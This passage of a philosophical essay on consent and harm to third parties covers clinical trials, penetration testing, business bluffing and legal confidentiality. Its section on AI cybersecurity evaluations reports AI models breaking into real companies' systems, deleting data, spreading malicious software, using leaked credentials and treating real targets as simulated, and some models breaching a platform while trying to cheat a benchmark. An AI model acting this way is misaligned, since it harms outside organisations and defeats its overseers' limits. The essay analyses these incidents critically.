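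The distances in *Lewis* were much shorter than in *Bolton*. A straight drive had to travel about 51 metres to reach the path, and a ball hit behind the batsman at the nearer end only 30.5 metres. But people had played cricket there since at least 1897, the park received at least ten million visits a year, and its chief officer knew of no similar injury elsewhere in the borough. The judge warned that a lack of reports does not prove that no one was injured, but he concluded that the chance of an accident was remote.

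Miss Lewis could have watched the game, and her friend saw the ball coming and ducked. That chance to protect herself is a reason to ask less of the council, but it isn't consent. A blind person walking on the same path would not have had that chance, and neither did Miss Stone, who was standing outside her front door behind a high fence.

### What a research volunteer can't sign for

People who volunteer for medical research sign detailed consent forms that describe the procedures, the known dangers and the right to leave. Nearly all of this concerns the volunteer. American federal rules require a review board to check that researchers have minimised the risks *to subjects*, and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The rules contain no matching test for risks to the people a subject lives with.

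The Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016 made it hard to ignore that a volunteer's consent does not cover outsiders. American researchers considered a human challenge trial, which would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines faster. Most adults who catch Zika have a mild illness or none at all, so a volunteer could reasonably agree. But the virus spreads through sex as well as mosquitoes, and infection during pregnancy can severely damage the fetus's brain. The worst harm could therefore have fallen on a child whose mother had never heard of the trial.

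Two American government research institutes asked an independent panel, led by the bioethicist Seema Shah, whether such a trial would be ethical. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (2017), concluded that a trial could be ethical in principle but would be premature at the time. Risks to people outside the trial were among the main reasons.

Researchers can reduce such risks by enrolling people who are less likely to pass the virus on, or by keeping volunteers in a clinic while they are infectious. Keeping them there can conflict with the right to leave that research ethics gives every volunteer. A boxer can similarly retire between rounds without endangering anybody, while a newly infected volunteer who leaves may take the virus home. He could agree beforehand to stay for a fortnight, but Zika can persist in semen for months, and few people would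 think it right to confine him for that long.

HIV trials have led to infections among outsiders. People whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable do not pass it on through sex. In some trials of possible cures, though, participants stop taking their drugs under supervision, because this is the surest way to find out whether the virus returns without treatment. It usually returns within weeks, and the participant can then infect a partner. Doctors in France published one such case in 2019, and doctors in Spain published another in 2020.

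A participant who says nothing and takes no precautions may well wrong a partner, but the researchers can't pass the whole responsibility to the participant. They plan the interruption knowing that it can make the participant infectious, and they can offer condoms, frequent tests or preventive drugs for partners. A researcher might reply that the participant's choice came between the trial and the infection, and Anna could say something similar about Ben's wife and the rent. But Anna didn't arrange for Ben to gamble with the rent, whereas the researchers planned the interruption.

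Researchers could also ask the partner. A partner who understands and accepts the risk has waived their own claim, which is much better than a waiver from the volunteer. This works only for partners researchers can identify, and contacting a partner may reveal that the participant has HIV. With Zika, a fetus can't consent, and nobody can ask the next person a mosquito will bite.

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist who later sat on the Zika panel, had drawn attention to these people in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). In a 2018 article in *Science*, Shah, Kimmelman and other members of the panel wrote that existing regulation and ethics oversight still dealt with bystander risk poorly. Whether review boards should fix this is less clear, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman devoted a 2007 article to the question. A board that tried to trace a trial's every effect on everyone would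 never finish, and ordinary law already protects strangers from careless scientists, as it does from careless motorists. But a board reviews the plan before anyone falls ill, so it can prevent harm that a court could only address afterwards.

### What a client can authorise

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its computers to find out whether criminals could. The testers look for weak points, get in if they can, and report what they found. Without permission, the same acts are crimes in most countries. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the system nor has consent from somebody who does.

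The client usually consents through a written scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack, the dates, and the methods they may use. The scope does for testers roughly what the rules of boxing do for Marcus and Lee, except that the parties write a new one each time. Anything not listed is off limits. If a tester finds a connection from the client's network into a supplier's, he must stop there, because the client can't waive the supplier's claim. Similarly, a client that rents its servers can let testers attack its own data and programs, but not the hosting company's machines.

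Security testers can be arrested even when their client has authorised the test. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test courthouse security, and the sheriff arrested two Coalfire employees who had entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. They had a letter of authorisation from the state, but the county maintained that it owned the building and that the state could not authorise anyone to break in. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020.

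If the county was right, the two men went in without permission from anyone entitled to give it. But they had excellent reason to think they had permission, so blaming them would have been harsh. The letter would have excused them without making the entry permissible.

### AI models that attacked the wrong targets

AI developers test their models' hacking skills with a similar exercise, the capture-the-flag challenge. A model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Because the target company doesn't exist, nobody needs to consent to the attack, as long as the model can't reach anyone real.

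Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, and the same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They also said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

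Other companies' models were involved in similar incidents. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing firm that had also built the Anthropic exercises. In a later post, Willison links to a report, confirmed by Google, that its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. OpenAI's agent instead reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved and that they breached the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which the testers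 deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic published the most about what its models wrote while they worked. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at its fictional target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. The model downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

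Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model generally described all this as a simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly marked the evidence as real in its reasoning in about 1% of cases.

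An internal research model looked for other targets after failing to reach its own, and broke into one of them. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to quit seven more times, and also broke into an outside party's machine.

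### A permission or an excuse

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because false instructions had led the models, arguably reasonably, to mistake real systems for simulated ones. By September it thought instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task. It also regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It is therefore safer to begin with a case involving a person.

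Dana, a human tester, attacks a server that she thinks her client built for the exercise, but it belongs to a dentist. The dentist has a claim that strangers stay out of his patients' files. He could waive that claim, but he hasn't, and Dana's belief about the server can't give her his permission because it isn't something he did. She may well have an excuse if her client assured her that the server was a dummy and she had no reason to doubt it. The recruit's opponent was in the same position if he didn't know that an officer had ordered the recruit into the ring.

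The Computer Misuse Act treats these questions separately. The offence requires that the intruder *knows* the access is unauthorised, so Dana could be acquitted if she made an honest mistake. But access without the consent of whoever controls it is still unauthorised, whatever she thinks.

Even if all of Dana's evidence pointed to a dummy server, the dentist can still demand that she delete what she copied and help repair the damage, which he could hardly do if he had agreed to the test. People can only act on the evidence they have, so in one good sense of the word it was permissible for her to attack the server, just as it is permissible for a doctor to prescribe a drug that every test shows to be safe. That may even be the sense that matters when we advise people what to do, but it doesn't remove the dentist's claim. Dougherty's view that the scope of consent depends on evidence doesn't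 help Dana, because the relevant evidence concerns what the dentist intended, and her client's assurance is evidence only about the client.

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 justified carrying on in different ways. Mythos 5 mostly wrote that no real party was involved, in which case there would have been no claim to waive. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but part of the exercise, which in effect means the company had waived its claim. Anthropic paused copies of the Opus 4.7 run and asked whether the model was authorised to enter the system. It answered yes in 75% of samples. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

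In another experiment, Anthropic showed Opus 4.7 evidence that the company was a real business that had operated for some years, and the model still acted against the company's site in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system refusing access cut this to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. An instruction from the test's operator stopped it entirely. It is good that the notice had such an effect, but the company should not have needed to post one, because a system is off limits to strangers even without a notice.

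A professional tester leaves alone whatever the scope doesn't list, but in these runs the models treated whatever they could reach as a permitted target. Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, which is a good reason to write one. Even if the instructions had listed the real company by name, though, the intrusion would still have wronged it, because Anthropic had no authority to put someone else's computers in scope.

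Anthropic believes that the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's software all belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to check whether it is malicious. These firms expected to encounter malicious programs and had built their systems to handle them. That did not mean they had agreed to anything, least of all to a stranger using leaked credentials to enter a customer database or any other.

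Whether a computer program can have or need an excuse is disputed. The people who run the tests can certainly need one, and a model's mistake about its surroundings doesn't excuse them. They could have checked whether the machines were online, so they didn't have to infer it from clues. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible.

The organisers most closely resemble the cricket club, since they aimed at nobody but ran an exercise from which something might escape. Of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, six got into an outside organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Lord Reid might have called that risk extremely small, at least for a single run. But laboratories run these tests in very large numbers, and the six runs happened within about four months, whereas the Cheetham club took 38 years to put six balls into the road. The companies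 also could not see the tests happening and had no chance to protect themselves. The two that Anthropic managed to reach before its July report had not noticed anything until it told them.

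## Business as poker: rivals, customers and neighbours

The cricket clubs did not want their balls to hit anyone, and Anthropic did not want its models to break into real companies, but a shop that cuts its prices usually means to take customers from the shop next door. Businesses also hide how much they would pay, and some save money by shifting costs onto others. Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", defended much of this conduct by comparing business to poker.

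### Carr's argument

In an extract in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr writes that business has "the impersonal character of a game", with its own strategy and ethics. A poker player may bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of poker for it. Carr concludes that nobody should think worse of business just because its standards differ from society's usual ones.

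In *The Business of Ethics*, Gillespie (1983) breaks the argument into steps. Business is a form of competition, and its rules differ from those of ordinary social life. Anyone who sticks to ordinary moral standards is at a clear disadvantage. So it isn't unethical to follow the current rules of business, which depend partly on the law and partly on what businesspeople generally do.

As it stands, this argument would also excuse the league of pickpockets. They compete under rules, and a member who refused to steal would come last. Carr's argument is much stronger if we add the premise that the people the bluffing affects are players too. Suppose a steel merchant and a car manufacturer's buyer haggle over a contract every spring. Each says "that's my final offer" several times, and neither believes the other. If one of them gave up bluffing, she would get worse terms. Neither has much to complain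 about, for the same reason that Ben can't complain about Anna's bluff.

Gillespie replies that business is not a game, because people's lives, plans and futures depend on it. That can't be the whole answer. A professional boxer may depend on boxing for his living, and may leave it with brain damage, but his opponent is still allowed to hit him. It matters more whether the people with so much at stake agreed to play. (Nor would it be enough to show that business *is* a game. As *Of Dice and Men* points out, bluffing belongs only to some games, and sprinters manage without it.)

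Gillespie is more persuasive about customers. They spent part of their lives earning the money they pay with, and he thinks this gives them a right not to be misled about what they are buying. A shopper who buys mouthwash has not agreed to a battle of wits with the manufacturer.

### Who entered the game

The mouthwash is one of Carr's own examples. By Gillespie's account, he defended selling a popular brand that contained a possibly harmful form of alcohol, because shops also sold cigarettes. He also defended selling master car keys by post, possibly to criminals, because shops also sold guns.

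Suppose the manufacturer chose that alcohol because it was cheap. Rivals may then lose sales. They entered the market knowing that others would try to undercut them, though perhaps not like this. The firm's chemists chose to work there, but that doesn't mean they agreed to whatever the firm does. Customers who don't know about the alcohol are like the tourist who sits down to play for matchsticks. A customer's child who drinks from the bottle didn't buy it, and neither did the people who live downwind of the factory.

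The seller and buyer of the car keys may both know exactly what they are doing, but the person whose car is stolen has no part in the sale. Carr's poker analogy would fit this case only if the winner could collect money from someone who wasn't playing.

Even an ordinary bluff can affect people who aren't in the room. In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood imagines a salesman called Zach, whose firm makes packaging machines for medicines. No customer has asked about the latest model, and his boss would almost give one away to get it into use. When a buyer called Abe asks for a discount, Zach says that other customers are interested and that his boss won't allow discounts. An hour later they agree on 20 per cent off. If Abe has paid too much, the medicines will probably cost patients and taxpayers more. Sherwood observes that a poker game is usually a "closed circle", whose result matters only to the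 people at the table, but that a business negotiation almost never is.

Daryl Koehn argued in 1997 that Carr's case is only as strong as the likeness between business and games, and that the likeness is weak. Sherwood cites Koehn on two of the differences: people in business have not all agreed to let others lie to them, and their deals affect third parties who had no say.

Sherwood also claims that most theories of consent require it from everyone an act could harm. That requirement is too broad. Abe's competitors may lose out if he gets a better machine, and Zach could hardly sell anything if he needed their permission. Zach needs consent only from people who have a claim that he not do what he is doing. Abe has such a claim because Zach is lying to him. A patient who pays a few pence more for her tablets is probably in the same position as Ben's wife, since the lie costs her money but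 Zach owed the truth to Abe, not to her. But the mouthwash drinker and the car owner have their own claims against people poisoning them or helping thieves to rob them, and an agreement among businesspeople can't remove those claims.

Gillespie excuses some executives who bluff. He thinks ordinary morality already makes allowances for hard circumstances, so business needs no special code. If your brakes fail on a mountain road, you may run into the car in front rather than go over the cliff. Similarly, a firm may spy on rivals who spy on it if it can't otherwise survive, but it should try to end the spying.

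The firm in the spying example harms only other spies, but the driver in front hasn't agreed to anything. Few people would blame you for hitting him, but he could fairly expect you to pay for the damage. A haulage company that had saved money by never checking its brakes would have a much worse defence, and the mouthwash manufacturer is more like the haulage company.

### Lying about your lowest price

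Recent defenders of lying in business mostly defend much less than Carr did. They discuss lies about reservation prices, the worst terms a negotiator would accept. If Zach would sell the machine for £60,000 but tells Abe that he can't go below £80,000, he is lying about his reservation price. Both men are taking part in the negotiation, so Carr's comparison with poker should work here if it works anywhere.

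Sherwood gives two reasons for denying that Abe has tacitly agreed to such lies. First, if Abe had agreed, saying so aloud should make no difference. But if Zach said, "My boss won't allow a discount, though this may or may not be true," Abe would have no reason to listen, and Zach lies because he hopes Abe will believe him. Second, many negotiators have not agreed to be lied to. A naive teenager buying a first car hasn't, and, as Applbaum says, even a buyer who expects the dealer to lie isn't necessarily consenting to it.

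Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, rejects the first reason. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players score points by telling convincing lies about themselves, and everyone who joins agrees to this. They can still fool each other, because they know that some of the stories are false but not which ones. This seems right, and poker works similarly. Ben had agreed to bluffing, but he still folded when Anna raised. But Strudler agrees with Sherwood on the second reason. He sees no good evidence that people in business negotiations generally consent to lies.

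Strudler's own defence relies on assumption of risk. He imagines Puritanical Paolo, who is disgusted by bluffing and announces to a group of poker players that he doesn't consent to anyone lying to him. They laugh, and he joins the game anyway. Strudler thinks they are still permitted to bluff him. On his account, a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. Paolo knew what would happen, and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him.

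Paolo's position differs from that of Kendra Knight, who told Michael Jewett not to play so roughly. Knight believed that Jewett had accepted her terms, whereas Paolo can see that the table has rejected his. Strudler thinks, like Dougherty, that people consent only if they mean to convey that they do, so he doesn't say, as one could, that Paolo waived his claim by sitting down, despite his announcement.

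Which description we choose hardly matters in poker, but in business much depends on Strudler's requirement of fairness. He thinks it is usually unfair to treat a gullible buyer as having assumed the risk of lies the buyer never suspected. He thinks it is also usually unfair to treat buyers as having assumed the risk of lies about the goods themselves, which can prevent them from getting what they think they are paying for.

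Strudler thinks lies about reservation prices can be fair because they help both sides with a shared problem. Each negotiator needs some idea of the other's limit, but whoever reveals hers first invites the other to exploit it. Bluffing lets the information come out slowly. Strudler once asked a taxi driver in Madrid to move about ten boxes, and the driver said there were far too many for his car. Strudler took him at his word, paid the fare on the meter and rented a car instead. The driver had only been starting to bargain over an extra charge, and he left cursing Strudler.

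Sherwood (2025), in *An Unreasonable Assumption*, thinks this story proves the opposite, since the lie lost the driver a fare that both men wanted him to earn. The lie was also about how much fits in a taxi, not strictly about price. Sherwood's more serious objection is that many people don't volunteer for the risk. Managers have to negotiate as part of their jobs, and most people need a home and a way to get to work, so sellers who lie to them impose the risk on them. He allows that tourists haggling in a bazaar might have assumed the risk, because they know the custom and can do without the rug.

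Someone who needs a house can still agree to its price, just as a fighter who needs the money can still agree to a fight. But agreeing to the price doesn't mean agreeing to let the seller invent a rival bidder. The steel merchant has probably assumed the risk of such lies, and the teenager probably hasn't. Strudler's defence applies only to people who knowingly take part in the bargaining. It doesn't cover the patient buying tablets, who has never heard of Zach and so has assumed no risk.

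### Losing customers to a rival

Nora and Owen run laundries in the same town. Owen washes 10,000 loads of sheets a year for a hotel. Each load costs him £4 and he charges £5, so he makes £10,000 a year. Nora then installs machines that use less hot water, which cuts her cost to £3.50 a load, including the machines. She offers the hotel a price of £4.50 a load, wins the contract, and makes £10,000 a year, the same amount that Owen loses.

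Nora didn't need Owen's consent to compete with him, so it doesn't matter whether he gave it by opening a laundry. She could have opened hers even if his had been the only one in town, he had sincerely believed that nobody would ever compete with him, and he had told everyone that he would never agree to it. Owen has no claim that the hotel keep sending him its sheets, though he does have a claim that Nora not smash his machines.

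In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill denies that disappointed competitors have a right to protection. In the part of the passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2024), he argues that it is "better for the general interest of mankind" that the prospect of disappointing others should not deter people from pursuing their aims.

Even if the general interest settles, as Mill argues, that Owen has no claim against Nora, it need not also settle that a neighbour has no claim against a sufficiently useful factory. A claim against losing customers would be peculiar because it would give Owen control over the hotel's money. The hotel could not change laundries without his permission. And if Nora had the same claim, then whenever they both wanted a contract that only one could have, the winner would wrong the loser. A neighbour's claim that nobody poison their pond doesn't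 give them any say over whom other people trade with.

So Nora harms Owen without wronging him. Owen had no claim for consent to remove, so this is not a case of consent reaching someone outside a practice. If Nora had won the contract by falsely telling the hotel that Owen's sheets had bedbugs, he would have lost the same £10,000, but she would have wronged both him and the hotel.

### Competition for other people's benefit

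In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath asks why a society would want its members to compete when the competitors would often be better off if they all agreed not to try so hard. If every runner trains for three hours a day, a less talented one has a reason to train for four. The others then have to do the same, and the most talented runner still wins. Sellers who keep undercutting each other are in a similar position. Heath compares them to passengers who each leave a newspaper on the train and together make it filthy.

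It is usually wrong to behave like this. In a competition the rules encourage it, according to Heath, because other people gain. Spectators see better races. Buyers pay less, and everyone else can judge from the resulting prices how scarce things are, which helps people waste less.

Carr had justified hard dealing by the players and the rules they accept. Heath instead bases the justification on competition's purpose of benefiting people who aren't competing, so it doesn't permit firms to make money in ways that defeat that purpose. His example is Hungarian paprika. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its farming and food production, the country had an epidemic of lead poisoning. Doctors and scientists traced it to manufacturers who were grinding up old paint, much of it lead-based, and adding it to paprika to improve the colour. Officials had to remove all the country's paprika from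 the shops and destroy it.

Heath says that these firms were exploiting what their customers couldn't see, and that their rivals came under pressure to copy them. Suppose every paprika manufacturer in Hungary had agreed beforehand that paint was allowed. No manufacturer could then have accused another of cheating, but people who ate the paprika would have had the same complaint as before.

Heath wants firms to follow something like the code of a good sport, which goes further than the law. They shouldn't profit from hidden information or from costs they push onto other people, and they shouldn't look for loopholes. They also shouldn't lobby against rules meant to correct such failures, as the petroleum industry did when it fought the ban on leaded petrol. Heath even objects to labelling food "now fat free" if it never contained fat. He allows hard bargaining but not deception, so Zach may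 drive Abe's price up, but presumably not by inventing other customers.

Firms, including AI developers, feel pressure to keep up with their rivals. If those rivals are already behaving badly, Heath thinks the pressure may excuse a firm for following them, but it doesn't make the conduct permissible. A manufacturer who added paint to his paprika only to avoid bankruptcy might deserve some sympathy, but he would still be poisoning people.

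### The same £10,000 from a neighbour

Now suppose that Nora never wins the hotel contract. Instead, she stops paying a contractor £10,000 a year to treat her waste water and lets it run into a stream. The dirty water kills £10,000 worth of fish each year at Ruth's trout farm downstream. The yearly gains and losses in the two cases are as follows.

| | Nora | Owen | The hotel | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
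| Nora undercuts Owen | +£10,000 | −£10,000 | +£5,000 | £0 | +£5,000 |
| Nora pollutes the stream | +£10,000 | £0 | £0 | −£10,000 | £0 |

In both cases Nora's accounts look equally healthy and someone else is £10,000 worse off. But when she undercuts Owen, washing the hotel's sheets costs 50p a load less than before, which over 10,000 loads accounts for the £5,000 in the last column. When she pollutes the stream, she moves a cost from herself to Ruth, and nothing becomes cheaper to do. Heath draws the same distinction between firms that lower their costs and firms that displace them onto others, and he adds that managers are usually best placed to know which they are doing.

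However, the totals are a poor guide to who has wronged whom. Suppose Nora had no new machines and won the hotel contract by accepting a smaller profit. If each load cost her £4, she would make £5,000, the hotel would save £5,000, and Owen would lose £10,000. The total would be zero, as it is when she pollutes the stream, but she still wouldn't wrong Owen. Heath follows Applbaum in treating a rival's loss as a real harm whose wrongness the wider benefits outweigh. Mill's description seems better here, because if Owen has no claim to the contract, Nora doesn't have to show that anything outweighs his loss.

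Or suppose the waste water killed only £6,000 worth of fish. The gain from polluting would then exceed the loss by £4,000, but Ruth would still have her claim. Nora could offer her £7,000 a year to put up with it. If Ruth accepted, she would be £1,000 better off than before and Nora £3,000 better off, and Nora would no longer be wronging her. If Ruth refused and Nora sent her the money anyway, then, like the Millers, Ruth would have been compensated for something she had tried to stop.

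Nora might pass on all her savings to her customers in lower prices. This is a problem for any view that justifies competition by its benefits to outsiders, because the outsiders who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. Heath avoids the worst of this problem by ruling out displaced costs altogether. Without some such limit, a firm could defend polluting Ruth's stream by pointing to the hotel's lower laundry bill.

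### How far business resembles sport

According to Heath, a good sport plays hard until the whistle goes and then helps her opponent up. He thinks people in business can learn from this. Critics reply that a footballer chooses to play football, whereas nearly everyone has to make a living in the market. One critic imagines a society that has to stage a few forced gladiatorial fights to appease the gods. People there might accept the fights as necessary but would still consider them much worse than fights between volunteers.

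Heath has since accepted that sport is voluntary and unserious in a way that making a living is not, but he replies that he never thought the market's justification depended on people choosing to take part. This is a reasonable answer about lower prices, because Owen had no claim against them, whether or not he had any choice about running a laundry. It is less satisfactory for lies and other conduct that would normally breach a claim. A dealer who lies to someone who needs a car to get to work can't say, as a boxer can, that the other person agreed to such treatment. He can say only that markets are good for people on the whole.

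Rivalry also plays a different role in business than in sport. Boxing requires an opponent, but the hotel would be just as pleased to get cheap, clean sheets without any competition. Athletes usually love their sport long before they are good at it, which gives them some reason to care about its spirit as well as its rules, while a firm that cares only about profit has no similar reason to care about the purpose of markets.

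Heath himself expects that competitive pressure would stop any corporation from keeping all of his rules in the near future. Ruth's fish are therefore at risk if only Nora's sportsmanship protects them. Nora may be willing to treat her waste water until another laundry stops treating its own and cuts its prices. A law that applied to both laundries would protect Ruth better.

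## The courtroom: parties, compelled witnesses and strangers

Ruth, the trout farmer, can sue Nora for the price of the fish. She can learn the rules of the contest beforehand and can usually drop the case, much as Lee can retire between rounds. Her choice is constrained, because she has no other lawful way to make Nora pay. But if Nora's lawyer picks apart Ruth's accounts in open court, Ruth can hardly complain that she never asked to be there.

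Nora can make that complaint. If she ignores a summons, the court will probably order her to pay anyway. Some defendants have agreed in advance to a particular court, for instance by signing a contract that names one, but people don't sign such contracts before letting dirty water into a stream.

Suppose Owen, who runs the other laundry in town, has seen the water coming out of Nora's pipe, and Ruth's lawyer subpoenas him. Owen would rather be at work. Unlike Ruth, he can't drop the case, and a judge can punish him if he refuses to answer. Lawyers can also harm people who never come to court, such as the former employee whom an advocate accuses of falsifying delivery records.

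Litigation could not work if it required everyone's consent. Nora could escape by declining to be sued, and Owen could keep what he saw to himself. Courts therefore have good reason to compel people to attend. This reason differs from the boxer's, which rests on consent, and it doesn't by itself justify everything a lawyer may want to do to people in court.

### Discrediting a truthful witness

Simon's *Authoritarian Legal Ethics* describes a lawyer defending a man accused of robbery. A witness will testify that the man was at the scene, and the lawyer knows this is true because her client has admitted it in confidence. The witness has an old conviction for perjury, and if the lawyer brings it up, the jury may well disbelieve the witness.

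Suppose the witness is testifying truthfully under subpoena, and a lawyer he doesn't know uses one of the worst things he ever did to persuade the jury that he is lying. The lawyer can't tell him that he chose to take part, as Anna could tell Ben.

No rule forbids the lawyer to bring up the conviction. On one view of legal ethics, she should therefore do what her client wants. Simon thinks she should weigh the principles behind the rules, including that the parties shouldn't mislead the jury and that even a guilty defendant is entitled to make the prosecution prove its case. The witness has at least some reason to care about the second principle, since he would want it respected if the police ever arrested him.

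The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4*, a model rule that American states adapt, forbids tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden somebody outside the lawyer-client relationship. It also forbids lawyers to gather evidence in ways that violate such a person's legal rights. But getting a client acquitted is a substantial purpose, so the lawyer may use the perjury conviction. A comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (2006) rules out questions that a lawyer asks in order to degrade a witness and does not reasonably believe to be relevant, so she presumably couldn't ask about his divorce. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* emphasises that lawyers need not put third persons before clients and that aggressive but lawful advocacy is allowed. These rules therefore protect a witness much less from humiliation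 that helps to win the case than from pointless humiliation.

Owen testifies truthfully about the pipe, and Nora has admitted to her lawyer that he is right. The lawyer asks him who used to wash the hotel's sheets, who washes them now, and how much money he lost. Owen answers honestly, and his answers make him look like a man with a grudge. Nora's lawyer can't defend this by appealing to the rights of a defendant facing prison. Ruth does have to prove her case, but because she is a fish farmer and not the state, that seems a much weaker reason to make an honest man look like a liar.

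### Alton Logan and the locked box

In 1982 a man with a shotgun killed Lloyd Wickliffe, an off-duty corrections officer who was guarding a McDonald's in Chicago. The police arrested Alton Logan. A month later, according to ABC News' *Innocent Man Free After 26 Years in Prison* (2008), public defender Dale Coventry asked one of his clients, Andrew Wilson, whether he was the gunman, and Wilson said he was. Coventry believed professional rules forbade him to tell anyone. He wrote an affidavit naming Wilson as the killer, took it to a notary, and locked it in a box.

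The prosecutors had three eyewitnesses and no physical evidence, and they asked for the death penalty. Coventry and his colleague Jamie Kunz followed the trial to learn the sentence. In CBS's *He Doesn't Understand Why Lawyers Kept a Secret*, Coventry says they thought they would somehow stop an execution. He says execution and life in prison differ very little morally, but professional ethics allows a lawyer to prevent a death. The jury chose life without parole, and the two lawyers kept quiet.

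Wilson had agreed that they could reveal his confession after his death. He died in prison in November 2007, and a judge overturned Logan's conviction the following April. Logan and Falbaum (2017), in *I Served 26 Years for Murder Even Though the Killer Confessed*, add that the box was fireproof and that Coventry at one point kept it under his bed. They also report that the police, like Wilson's lawyers, withheld evidence. Six days after Logan's arrest, the police matched a shell from the restaurant to a shotgun they had seized while looking for Wilson, and they hid the match from Logan's lawyers.

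Logan was a defendant in his own trial, but a bystander to the relationship between Wilson and his lawyers, Coventry and Kunz. The lawyers may have wronged Logan by staying silent, even though they never accused him of anything and other people had put him in prison. If a bus driver had overheard Wilson's confession, most of us would think he owed it to Logan to tell somebody. If the lawyers owed Logan less than the bus driver did, that must be because of what they owed Wilson. But if they already owed it to Logan to speak up, it is hard to see how promising Wilson not to could remove that duty.

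The best argument for their silence is that Wilson talked only because he could rely on it. Without confidentiality, Coventry might have learned nothing, and Logan would still have been in prison, with no affidavit to help him later. This may well be true, but it shows only that Wilson's confiding in a lawyer left Logan no worse off, not what the lawyer owed Logan after that. The argument also assumes that any exception to confidentiality would have silenced Wilson. A rule could let lawyers speak in such cases while forbidding prosecutors to use the confession against the client, and it isn't obvious that many clients would then stay silent.

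The ABA's rules have moved some way towards people in Logan's position. The wording of *Model Rule 1.6* before 2002 let lawyers reveal a client's plan to commit a crime likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm, but not a crime already committed. Logan's execution would not have been a crime by Wilson, so that wording would not have permitted even the rescue that Coventry and Kunz had in mind. (Each state has its own version, and Illinois's may have differed.)

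In the ABA's October 2024 text, *Rule 1.6(b)(1)* allows a lawyer to reveal what he reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The exception no longer requires that the client be planning a crime. The ABA's policymaking body voted in August 2026 to clarify its confidentiality rules, according to Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment*, so the wording may have changed.

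An ABA comment that the Oregon State Bar quotes imagines a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. His lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water run a present and substantial risk of a life-threatening or debilitating disease, and if telling is necessary to reduce the danger. Those people needn't have any connection with the client. (Ruth's trout wouldn't qualify.)

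The 2024 wording probably would not have helped Logan. Before the jury decided, his death wasn't reasonably certain, and afterwards the state intended to keep him alive. Logan told CBS that both sentences were death sentences, since a man can easily be murdered in a dangerous prison. Unless that danger meets the rule's standard, a lawyer who reads the rule literally would still have to keep quiet. Illinois has since gone further than the ABA in one respect. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* explains that the state's lawyers *must* reveal what is necessary to prevent these harms, whereas the ABA says only that they *may*. Both rules cover the same two harms, which do not include imprisonment.

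Lawyers can sometimes warn an outsider without revealing a client's secret. Hudson (2026), in *Client insists on lying in loan application?*, reports on an ABA ethics opinion that recommends a "noisy withdrawal" when a client is determined to lie to a lender. The lawyer resigns and disowns her work, and the lender can draw its own conclusions. This would not have helped Logan, because Coventry and Kunz had no part in his case and nobody would have connected their resignation with him.

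### The value of the system as a whole

Coventry told CBS that the system wouldn't work without confidentiality. More generally, defenders of advocacy say that courts reach the truth and do justice more often when each side has a determined lawyer than under any other arrangement. Critics call this argument the "adversary system excuse".

David Luban, one of the best known of these critics, argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that the most anyone can show is that the adversary system is no worse than the alternatives. That may be reason enough to keep the system, but it is a weak excuse for wronging a particular person. Daniel Markovits draws on Luban and others in *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008). *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice*, Zipursky's (2010) review of that book, sets out three of Markovits's objections.

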